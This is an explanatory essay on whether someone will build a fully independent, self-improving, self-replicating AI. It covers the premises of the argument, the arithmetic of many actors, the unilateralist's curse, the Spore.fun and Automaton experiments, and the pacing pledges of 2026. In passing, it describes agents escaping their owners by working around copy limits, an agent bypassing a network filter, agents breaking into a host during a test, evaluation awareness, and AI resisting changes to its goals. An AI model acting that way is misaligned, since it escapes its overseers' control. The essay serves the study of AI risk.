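# Will someone build a fully independent, self-improving, self-reproducing AI, and could its goals be known in advance?

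## The argument and its terms

An independent AI is an artificial intelligence system that keeps running and acting without anyone's permission, money or upkeep. Computer scientists, philosophers and many people on internet forums have asked what would happen if such a system could also improve its own abilities and copy itself from machine to machine. A common answer is that somebody will eventually build one, and that nobody can know beforehand what it would want. On this view, people would be afraid of it, it would have reason to be afraid of them, and this mutual fear could lead to war. The argument involves both engineering and economics, and its last step belongs to the theory of why wars start.

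### The argument in numbered form

1. An AI system that runs, improves and copies itself without people is possible.
2. Sooner or later someone will build one.
3. Nobody can know its goals beforehand.
4. People will fear it, and it will have reason to fear people.
5. So conflict between it and people is likely.

The argument seems to have no single author. People keep reconstructing it in parts, and those who supply one part often reject another. In *The Artificial Intelligence Conundrum*, a thread on The Philosophy Forum, Devans99 (2019) imagined that "some researcher somewhere comes up with a true AI", which might then copy and upgrade itself over the internet, and guessed that a human-controlled off switch would leave it "insecure and paranoid". Yet Devans99 also thought that people should be able to train such a machine to behave morally. When Marchesk (2023) asked the same forum about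 the danger in *Will the lack of AI Alignment will be the end of humanity?*, Leftist replied that "someone eventually would make evil AI", but that it could never do enough damage to justify keeping the technology from hobbyists. Isopod put a similar question to Physics Forums in *Fearing AI*, and one person replied that rules would be useless because "someone will try something dangerous". ChrisA, in a comment at Econlib (2016), found it "inevitable that AI will eventually be developed". *A Primer On Risks From AI*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, answers "Yes, sooner or later" to the question of whether people will manage to build a machine with general intelligence.

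The conclusion does not follow from the four premises as they stand. Rival states have feared each other for decades without fighting, so the argument needs a further step from fear to war, which the forum versions usually leave out. A weaker conclusion, that such a system will one day exist, needs only premise 2. Premise 2 implies premise 1, since nobody can build something impossible, but premise 1 does not imply premise 2. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Bengio claims that someone could build a dangerous autonomous AI once the principles of superintelligence are known. He says explicitly that this does not show that anyone will, and he addresses that question separately by describing who might do it and why.

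Someone could build the system and know its goals. In the simplest route to disaster that Bengio describes, a person builds an AI with the explicit aim of destroying humanity, and the builder's knowledge of that goal does not improve the outcome. Someone might also build the system without any mutual fear arising. Few people would fear a program that covers its costs by running dull websites and gives no weight to its own survival, and the program would have no reason to resist an off switch. Ignorance of the goals is therefore not strictly necessary for a war, but it makes fear more likely because people tend to be wary of what they cannot predict.

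Premise 3 also has two readings. The weak reading is that nobody today can say what some future builder's system will pursue, which is true but not very interesting, since nobody knows who the builder will be. The strong reading is that even the builder, with the finished system and every available test, could not find out before releasing it. The weak reading may be enough to frighten the public, but only the strong one implies that careful checking could not have helped.

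Calling such a war "likely" is also a strong claim. Its probability is the chance that someone builds the system, times the chance of mutual fear once it exists, times the chance that the fear leads to fighting. If each chance were 80 per cent, for illustration, the probability of war would be about 51 per cent, and if each were 60 per cent, it would be about 22 per cent. A low chance of such a war would not make these systems safe, because some routes to disaster, including Bengio's mass murderer, don't involve mutual fear.

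### Models, agents and goals

Most AI systems in today's debate are built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue and answer text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model, which lets them cut off a customer. Others publish the file, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, and they cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

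A model alone only produces output. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account, so that it can work through a task in many steps. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for such agents, spread quickly in early 2026. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, a LessWrong post from that spring, everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another fits into text files of about 50 kilobytes, while a model, usually running on a company's servers, does the computation.

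Saying that an agent wants something need not mean that it feels anything. A chess program wants to win in the sense that, whatever its opponent does, it picks moves that lead towards a win. "Fear" can likewise mean only that the system has reason to treat people as a threat to what it pursues. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. *Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 LessWrong essay, illustrates the difference with an AI that only answers questions. This AI needs at least the goal of answering, though its defenders suppose it needs no goals, and that goal leads to others, such as gathering information, choosing efficient ways to solve problems and improving its own code.

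Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. By this definition, an AI that carries out a murderer's instructions is well aligned. Bengio therefore also requires the system to respect human rights and the well-being of humanity.

### Three properties that come in degrees

Independence is easiest to measure by asking who could stop the system, and how. A program that waits for a click before each action has none. One that works overnight on its owner's account has a little, and one that earns the money to rent its own servers has more, although the servers' owner or the power company can still shut it off. A participant in Isopod's thread took the strict view that robots which cannot repair themselves still depend on people and so are not autonomous. A solar-powered weather buoy is perhaps the nearest thing to an independent system that neither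 improves nor reproduces itself, since it may report for years unattended. Bengio uses "fully autonomous" to mean an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce. His definition concerns goals rather than supplies and permissions, so a system could meet it while still depending on people for both.

Self-reproduction, which many sources call self-replication, means setting up a working copy of oneself on another machine without human help. A computer worm does this, though it does not improve. The degree of self-reproduction depends on how much the surroundings supply. An OpenClaw agent can rent a server with its owner's credentials, upload its 50 kilobytes and start the copy. On a slow home connection of ten megabits a second, the upload takes a fraction of a second. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the size of a model with 500 billion weights at about a terabyte, which would take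 more than nine days to upload on the same connection. The agent's upload is small because it leaves out the model, so the copy still needs a host, a source of money and a company willing to give it access to a model.

Self-improvement means that an AI system makes itself more capable, or builds a more capable successor, without human researchers. Ramana Kumar, a researcher interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, distinguishes it from ordinary training, in which a system gets better at its tasks but cannot change its own design. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, separates improvements to hardware, learning, code and the system of goals. He expects diminishing returns on every level but thinks small gains across all of them could add up to a mild form of superintelligence.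 A model that helps to train its successor is partly self-improving, but it is neither independent nor self-reproducing, because it runs on its owner's machines, at its owner's expense, and stops when its owner tells it to.

An AI that can improve itself may choose not to. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, observes that an AI about to make a more capable version faces an alignment problem, since the new version might not share its goals. He argues that much depends on the order in which three abilities arrive: improving itself, recognising the risk from a misaligned AI, and aligning the improved version. An AI that recognises the risk before it can align the improved version has a reason not to build it. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely, though he allows that some systems might improve themselves without seeing the danger.

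At least one project has claimed all three properties at once. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program, is described as a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" that requires no human operator, and it is supposed to stop existing when it cannot pay its bills. Its creator, known as Sigil, reports in the same document buying more servers for the agents to run on. The strict definition of independence rules out such upkeep by a person. ForkLog (2026) quotes the reply of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum: "Bro, this is wrong." He objected to putting more distance between AI systems and human feedback. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* links the project to the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence bit by bit, without the need for a war.

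### Von Neumann and Good

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wondered whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. The machine would need a complete description of what it was to build. If that description were part of the machine, the description would seemingly have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution was to use the description twice. A constructor follows it as instructions to build the new machine. A copier then duplicates it without interpreting it, and a controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Some years later, biologists found that cells use DNA in both ways.

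Von Neumann worked the scheme out for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. *Self-Constructing Machines* (2025) concludes that replication requires only enough logical organisation, not a vital force. *Fully self-directed replication* traces how later designs shrank, from a grid by E. F. Codd in 1968, through the loops that Christopher Langton designed in the 1980s, to a loop of only six cells in 1993. It also mentions a rule of Edward Fredkin's under which every pattern on the grid replicates, even a photograph, so the replication is surely due to the grid rather than the pattern. None of these patterns improves itself, and all of them depend on somebody keeping the computer on.

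I. J. Good, a British mathematician, introduced self-improvement to the argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a LessWrong summary of the philosopher's 2010 paper, gives the reasoning in three steps: there will be human-level AI; if so, there will soon be AI above that level; if so, there will soon be AI far above it. Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are catastrophes such as nuclear war, and gives it a rough date, "before long" or "soon after". The forum argument gives only "eventually" as its date, so it could not be refuted by any length of time passing without such an AI.

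Good's argument does not require the machine to be independent. It might run in a data centre where people could still switch it off. The popular version adds independence. *The Future Threat of AI* (2014) quotes Stephen Hawking's warning to the BBC that full artificial intelligence would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster.

### Where people disagree

Bengio's case that such a system is possible starts from the near-consensus that brains are biological machines. He says that anyone who denies computers could match them must believe in a supernatural ingredient or doubt that intelligence is a matter of computation. Joshs, in Marchesk's thread, rejects the premise, arguing that machines are "appendages of us", as a web is of a spider, and develop only along with their makers. But a computer worm, unlike a web, can keep spreading after its author has lost all control of it.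 Rohlf (2024) objects that fears of AI replication seldom come with any analysis of computer science fundamentals or of the economics.

Those who think someone will build such an AI point to how many people might try. Chalmers expects the main obstacles to involve motivation rather than capacity. In *Apocalypse A.I*, Shermer (2017) doubts that the alarm about AI is justified and expects slow progress to leave plenty of time to develop fail-safe devices.

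People who think the AI's goals would be unknowable or uncontrollable disagree about why. The historian Bess argues in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI* that a truly autonomous machine would revise its moral code as it saw fit. An article in TIME warns of nearly the opposite, that there is no known way to adjust an AI's goal once it has one and improves itself, and that the system would resist any attempt. A fixed goal should at least be easier to identify than one that changes. In the comments under *A Primer On Risks From AI*, one reader proposed settling the matter by testing the machine in a virtual world, and another asked what would happen if the machine noticed it was being tested. Researchers now call this recognition evaluation awareness.

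*Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* argues that any AI which recognises itself as part of its own plan will acquire certain instrumental goals, whatever its main goal, and that these will often lead to conflict. Omohundro (2008) predicts that outside limits on a system's self-improvement will lead to an "arms race" of measures and countermeasures. Both are predictions about what the system will want, so using them to show that it would have reason to fear people means giving up part of premise 3. A member of Devans99's thread thought that a very powerful AI would ignore people or guide them, because killing them would waste time and resources. In *Temptation*, Hibbard (2009) considers a contest between AI and humanity the less likely threat. He expects AI to give a small group of people power over everyone else, and people would then fear that group.

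## The view that someone will eventually build it

Premise 2 would be true if a single developer built an independent AI at any time from now on, whether deliberately or by accident, even if most developers did not want one. Its defenders therefore argue from the money at stake, the spread of technology and the difficulty of getting everybody to hold back, and say little about any particular company's plans.

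### Incentives and rivalry

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) holds that if humanity becomes capable by 2100 of building AI that could permanently disempower it, someone will build such AI by then. People are disempowered when they lose the ability to determine their own future, much as chimpanzees have lost it to humans. Dung counts humanity as capable of building something if it would succeed with enough effort from states, companies and other key actors and too little resistance from opponents. He is therefore predicting that, once such AI is possible, key actors will put in enough effort to build it and their opponents will do too little to stop them.

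Dung argues partly from incentives. An AI that could do most human work would be worth vast sums, and armed forces would want one because their rivals might get one. Large companies and governments have already spent heavily on work toward such an AI. Dung expects the most capable machine they can get to be dangerous as well, even if nobody intends it to be. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates this kind of incentive with an analogy to tables. If people will buy tables and carpenters can only make flammable ones, they have an incentive to make those, even though their customers would prefer fire-resistant ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and that competition may make it attractive to deploy the imperfectly controlled ones anyway.

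Dung also argues that the technology will spread. Computing power gets cheaper, and new algorithms are hard to keep secret. Other companies and governments can therefore soon build what one leading laboratory can, and eventually private citizens can too. If present methods already suffice in principle, cheaper hardware would bring such AI within reach even if all research stopped. The more groups can build it, the greater the chance that one of them is reckless, malicious or ignorant. Once small groups can build it, Dung doubts that even strict surveillance could restrain them all.

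Dung argues that people could have reason to build such an AI, even though almost nobody wants to lose control of the future, because the risk is neither obvious nor certain. People can reasonably disagree about whether a system is dangerous, partly because new abilities often appear without warning, so among many able groups some will badly underestimate the danger. Carlsmith is also pessimistic about international coordination, because the actors involved differ so widely in caution. But he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and he allows that the world might "get its act together" after things go wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that critics have questioned whether AI this powerful will be feasible by 2070, the date in Carlsmith's argument, though such doubts are a weaker objection to the premise that someone will build it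 "eventually".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a single builder would be enough to cause human extinction. "It" is a superintelligence, an AI able to outmanoeuvre all of humanity, made by methods like today's, in which developers train a system without designing its inner workings. The title is a conditional, so it could be true even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that someone will if companies and countries keep racing each other, but they also call for an international agreement to prevent it, which suggests they don't think it is inevitable. If a weaker AI started a fight with people and lost, and alarmed governments then halted all work on stronger systems, that would be a reason to doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence,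 but not a reason to doubt what would happen if someone did.

Neither version quite establishes premise 2, because both concern powerful AI and the premise concerns independent AI. An AI could be powerful enough to disempower humanity and still depend on the company that owns it to pay for its electricity. It could presumably free itself if it tried, but whether it would try depends on its goals, which Dung covers in a separate premise. Incentives are a strong reason to expect that someone will build very powerful AI, but a weaker reason to expect that anyone will give up control of it. They mainly favour obedient systems, since an owner earns nothing from an AI that keeps its own income.

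### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that *n* groups are able to build an independent AI, and that each has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that a given group does not build it is 1 − *p*. To get the chance that no group builds it, multiply 1 − *p* by itself once for each group, which gives (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one group does is the remainder:

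1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 20 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of building the system in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, even though any particular group will probably fail. To keep the chance of any group succeeding below 10 per cent over ten years, each of the 20 groups would need a yearly chance of no more than about one in 1,900.

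"Whatever the others do" is a large assumption. Real groups buy similar chips, read the same research and often live under similar laws, so one obstacle may stop them all. If the chance of such an obstacle is even, the figure for one year halves, from 64 to 32 per cent. The chance in later years depends on the obstacle.

| Assumption (20 groups, starting at 5% a year each) | Within one year | Within ten years |
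|---|---|---|
| No shared barrier | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Even chance of one permanent barrier | 32% | 50% |
| Even chance of a barrier, settled afresh every year | 32% | 98% |
| No shared barrier, but each group's chance halves every year | 64% | 87% |

A permanent barrier, perhaps some fact about computing that makes such systems unworkable, limits the total chance no matter how many groups try or how many years pass. A ban that governments must keep renewing is more like a barrier decided anew each year, which delays the outcome without ruling it out. In the last row, the yearly chance shrinks so fast that the total stays below certainty however long one waits. So "someone will eventually do it" follows from the arithmetic only if the yearly chance does not shrink towards zero.

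A year without a success would also be evidence that a permanent barrier exists. If the probability of a barrier started at 50 per cent, that year would raise it to 74 per cent. The forum argument leaves this out. The 5 per cent figure is invented, though, and nobody has a good way to measure the real one. The formula is useful for little more than showing how small risks accumulate.

### The unilateralist's curse

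A group need not be malicious to build such an AI. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider several actors who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that would affect all the others. If each acts on private judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for everyone, because their judgements differ and the most optimistic actor can go ahead without the others' agreement.

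Suppose, as an invented example, that releasing a certain AI would do one unit of harm. Each actor estimates the value of the release with some error, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. An actor who overestimates the value by more than one unit will think the release beneficial and go ahead. A single actor has a 16 per cent chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one actor makes it is 58 per cent among five who judge independently, and 97 per cent among twenty. If the harm were three units, the chance among twenty would be under 3 per cent. The curse is therefore most serious when the harm is real but easy to miss, as in the situation Dung describes.

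Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives as examples the release of rabbits in Australia and a single country's decision to geoengineer the climate. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Someone about to release an independent AI could similarly reason that if nineteen other groups could have released one and have not, they may know of a reason not to.

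*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that an actor who reasons like this is already less subject to the curse. The post is offered as a supplement to the original model, not a refutation. The model's actors are naive, because they learn nothing from what the others do. As a remedy, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recommends that actors give weight to the group's view before going ahead. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that history does not clearly favour conformity, which Bostrom and his co-authors concede. This is a fair objection to a general rule, since plenty of useful inventions began with one person whom others thought mistaken. It has less force for a step that nobody can undo. Unlike a bad medicine, which can be withdrawn from sale, a program that keeps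 copying itself may continue to run after its author wants to stop it.

### Attempts to set an AI free

An independent AI could come about through deliberate release, as a by-product of commercial agents, or by escaping its owners' control. Deliberate release is the easiest to document because people who attempt it tend to publicize it.

Some people who would build such an AI have idealistic motives. An AI that obeys orders would serve a tyrant as readily as it would serve anyone else, so a person might prefer one that cared for humanity and took orders from nobody. Others distrust benevolent rulers of any kind, and a tyrant would be unlikely to want a rival. Curiosity may be the more common motive. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect some developers to release agents as open-ended experiments, and compare this to the beginnings of Bitcoin and the World Wide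 Web.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence for AI agents. At Level 1, an agent uses tools, but a person pays for everything and can stop it by closing an account. At Level 2, it earns at least what it costs to run, though whoever hosts it can still shut it down. At Level 3, it starts copies on other machines faster than anyone removes them. At Level 4, it also rewrites its strategies and code as conditions change. As of April 2026, they knew of no agent that had reached Level 4.

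The best-documented attempt is Spore.fun, launched in December 2024 by Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a computing project. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied it by collecting 17,214 posts from the original agent, tracing payments and interviewing its developers. Each agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. It issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mostly to speculate, and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software then copied the agent's settings with random changes, such as to how often it posted, and gave the child its own wallet. An agent that missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself.

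The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Adam and Eve had started from identical code, but within weeks Adam was posting that his offspring should have no features for human interaction, while Eve welcomed people's suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what each had stored in memory from its social media exchanges, combined with the language model's randomness, and not to a conscious decision.

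Phala advertises that the agents evolve without human intervention, but Hu and Rong found people involved at nearly every stage. Human traders supplied much of the money. The developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice after automated traders began buying each new coin the moment it appeared. They also kept a kill switch. The social network X, where the agents found their buyers, capped the number of posts, required a phone number from accounts that used its developer tools, and could suspend any account it judged inauthentic. All the agents ran on the same language model, which none of them could improve. They reached parts of Levels 2 and 3 by paying for computing and producing offspring, but they remained under their developers' control. According to Solana Compass' *Spore* (2026), the experiment looked dormant in October 2026.

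Conway Research's Automaton came a year later. *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026) reported it as the first self-sustaining AI agent, although Spore.fun's agents had already paid for their own computing. A person who starts an automaton gives it a name and a first instruction, called the genesis prompt. The program then creates a wallet and works in a loop of thinking, acting and observing the result. When its credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. It can edit most of its own code. To reproduce, it rents another virtual machine, puts money in the child's wallet and writes the child's genesis prompt.

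The design leaves people a good deal of influence. The first rule in each automaton's constitution, a file the program is not supposed to change, forbids harming people even if the automaton cannot survive otherwise. The creator may audit every change to the code and can top up the account with a single command. Conway Research supplies the servers, and most of the language models it offers belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, any of which could refuse to serve an automaton. It also offers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that another host could run if Conway closed.

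TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Sigil Wen, the project's creator, claimed that thousands of agents were already running and that they used up $1,000 server credits within minutes as they competed for revenue. Nobody has independently confirmed these figures. Even if they are right, they don't show that the agents can earn back what they spend.

Wen argues that building autonomous AI in the open is safer than building it in secret. Vitalik Buterin objected more to the project's loss of human feedback, but he also warned of an irreversible outcome once AI becomes powerful enough to be a real danger, as ForkLog reported. Both men appealed to the public good and came to opposite conclusions, and the code went online because Wen, the optimist, had written it. This is a small example of the unilateralist's curse, though it matters little when the program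 is harmless.

Spore.fun and Automaton are good evidence that people will try to build such an AI, which suggests that the number of willing groups in the formula is well above zero. They are much weaker evidence that anyone will soon succeed, because each project's agents ran on infrastructure that its makers operated or helped to operate. They therefore help little in estimating each group's chance of success.

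### By-products and escapes

Most people who deploy an agent to make money want to keep the money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that reproduces. In the first, all the copies draw on one wallet that the developer set up, so the developer can stop them by emptying it. In the second, each copy has its own wallet and pays the developer a share of its surplus. In the third, each copy keeps everything. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer the arrangements that pay them, at least at first. They also point out that a profitable agent on a single platform can lose its whole income if the platform suspends its account. Moving the agent to several providers reduces that risk but makes it harder for anyone, including the owner, to stop the agent.

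The owner may then disappear, leaving the AI independent even though nobody chose to set it free. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) ask what happens to an agent on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, when its owner dies or loses the password to its wallet. The wallet doesn't expire, and the program goes on trading and paying its bills. Nobody checks whether its behaviour is changing, though markets still reward some behaviour and punish the rest. If it runs out of money it stops, but anybody who sends it more can start it again, even decades later. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, after domestic animals that have gone wild.

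Their paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035 that would require every such agent to have a human owner and an heir. In the story, an agent evades the standard by hiring people to pose as its owner. The infrastructure is real, but the only case they cite as proof that the idea is not hypothetical is Spore.fun. Its developers had a kill switch, and it seems to have gone quiet once the excitement faded. Many ownerless agents would presumably go quiet too, because markets change and nobody would be there to fix the agents.

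Still, a very low chance per agent could be enough. If 10,000 agents were running and each had one chance in 10,000 a year of becoming both ownerless and self-supporting, the chance of at least one such agent in a year would be 63 per cent. Such agents might also become more capable without expensive training of new models. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a LessWrong post, suggests that they would do this by passing on improved tools and strategies to each new generation. It illustrates this with a story about one agent's thousands of descendants but offers no data. The agents at Spore.fun did inherit altered settings, but five generations in one volatile market are too few to show steady improvement.

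In an escape, the system leaves even though its owners intend to keep it. Suppose a team gives its agent access to a server and adds a routine that prevents it from running a second copy. If the agent's task is to keep its programs free of errors, it might treat the routine as a fault and work around it. It could do this without hating people or wanting freedom. The chance of an escape depends on how capable the system is, what it pursues and how well its owners guard it, so a cautious developer with a very capable model may run a greater risk than a careless one with a weak model. Experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves are most relevant to this route.

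### Open-weight models and the number of groups

The number of groups that could try to build such an AI depends largely on how many have a sufficiently capable model. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Running one costs far less, so each open-weight release means many more groups could try, and the developer cannot revoke their access afterwards.

The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones on general tests of ability. These tests seldom measure whether a model can earn a living or hide from people, so a model with a lower score might be good enough for an independent agent.

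If today's open-weight models are good enough for an independent AI, a very large number of groups can already try to build one, and something other than the model must explain why they have failed so far. If an independent AI needs abilities that only the best closed models have, a few companies decide for now whether anyone can build it, and they and governments have some time to prepare. That period would end when someone published an equally capable open-weight model. Suppose that five companies each had a 5 per cent chance a year of producing an independent AI, by design or by accident. The chance that at least one of them did so in a given year would be 23 per cent. If 500 groups could then download such a model and each had only a 0.1 per cent chance a year, the chance that at least one of those groups did so would be 39 per cent. Even if open-weight models always lagged behind closed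 ones, this would only be delayed, because they would eventually reach any fixed level of ability.

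## The view that it will not be built or can be prevented

A small yearly chance per group adds up to near certainty only if the groups keep trying and nothing stops them. People who reject premise 2 doubt that both conditions will hold. Some point to technologies that societies could have built but did not. Others think nobody has much use for an AI they can't control. Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to.

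### Technologies that people have held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the world need not follow a fixed technological path. People never build most of the machines they could, usually because the machines would be worthless, like one that spreads caviar on roads. She argues that an AI likely to ruin whoever built it would also be worthless, and that people would build it only by mistake.

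Her list also includes technologies of obvious value. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then drew up guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Grace also thinks that economic incentives are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was holding penicillin back, though, and the delay ended after eleven years, so this example is better evidence that such an AI will be built later than that it will never be built.

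Human reproductive cloning comes closer to never having happened. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has yet shown that they have cloned a person. Grace points out that countries barely pursue the cloning or genetic alteration of people, without any explicit agreement between them, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive. A scientist in China did edit the genes of babies, and went to prison for it, so a prediction that somebody would eventually do this would have been right. But his experiment affected only a few children, and anyone who wanted more would have had to repeat it, whereas an AI that copies itself might spread after a single release.

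How well restraint works depends on what a technology costs, how easily others can see someone building it, and what the builder gains. Training a frontier model differs greatly from setting an agent free in all three respects.

| Activity | Cost | Visibility | Payoff to whoever does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a person | Within reach of a well-equipped laboratory | Low | Small |
| Making nuclear weapons | A national programme | High, because of the plants and materials | Large for a state that feels threatened |
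| Training a frontier model | Affordable for few companies and states | High, because of the data centres | Very large |
| Setting free an agent that runs on an open-weight model | A rented server | Low | Small, since the agent keeps its income |

Training most resembles making nuclear weapons. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. But the nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. As Grace mentions, Leo Szilárd and other physicists arranged for journals to withhold nuclear research that might have helped Germany, but the United States still built the bomb. Later efforts have kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, which is a considerable achievement for arms control, but premise 2 is true if even one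 developer builds such an AI.

Setting an agent free is more like cloning. It is easy to hide and brings in little money, so restraint would have to depend largely on custom. As examples of how well custom can work, Grace notes that almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to, and that few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they think them prettier than modern ones. But a few people will always ignore a custom, and Spore.fun and Automaton show that some developers think it is a good idea to let an agent fend for itself.

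Grace would probably reply that "eventually" is the wrong standard. She suspects that people treat any nonzero force as unlimited, and so see no value in delaying AI unless it can be delayed forever. A thirty-year delay would not refute premise 2, but it would give researchers more time to learn how to check an AI's goals.

### Whether rivals can slow down together

A common objection to restraint is that a company that slows down will fall behind rivals that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if neither does.

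Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, doubts that the comparison holds for AI. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build a superintelligence. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds it alone, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the resulting world is also somewhere between what each country would have chosen.

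Suppose that a country values extinction at 0, a world on its own terms at 1, a world on its rival's terms at *v*, and the compromise halfway between the last two. Rushing while the rival holds back is then worth 0.5. Holding back as well is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which is more than 0.5 whenever *v* is above one ninth. The country would therefore prefer to rush alone only if it thought its rival's world almost as bad as extinction. But if the rival is already rushing, the country should rush too, because coming first gives both a lower risk and a better outcome.

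Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Each player's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so a government that is sure the other side will race may cause the race. Carlsmith doesn't claim that real governments are certain to be in this position, since a government that thinks the risk is imaginary will race whatever the others do. He is more hopeful about regulation within a country, because a state can compel its companies. No comparable authority exists between countries, and he thinks creating one could itself be dangerous.

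### The promises of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more capable models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Carlsmith calls slowing down while ahead "burning a lead" and points out that the time gained is limited by the size of the lead.

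On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and praised the statement, but noted that it called only for preparations and not for a slower pace now. The statement does not commit the signatories or their employers to anything.

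The signatories don't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who considers coordination necessary for survival because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

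OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it lifted on 28 August. In late September OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced that decision to an agent that had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so it would decide for itself when to resume. By early December, *AI #197* (thezvi) was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so OpenAI was releasing new models again.

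The heads of several AI companies have begun to ask for a slowdown. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* summarises an essay of 12 September by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own. He now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time well. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. The New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal from the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI, who asked the companies to agree on a framework for pacing. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, which suggests they have limited faith in what their own laws can do.

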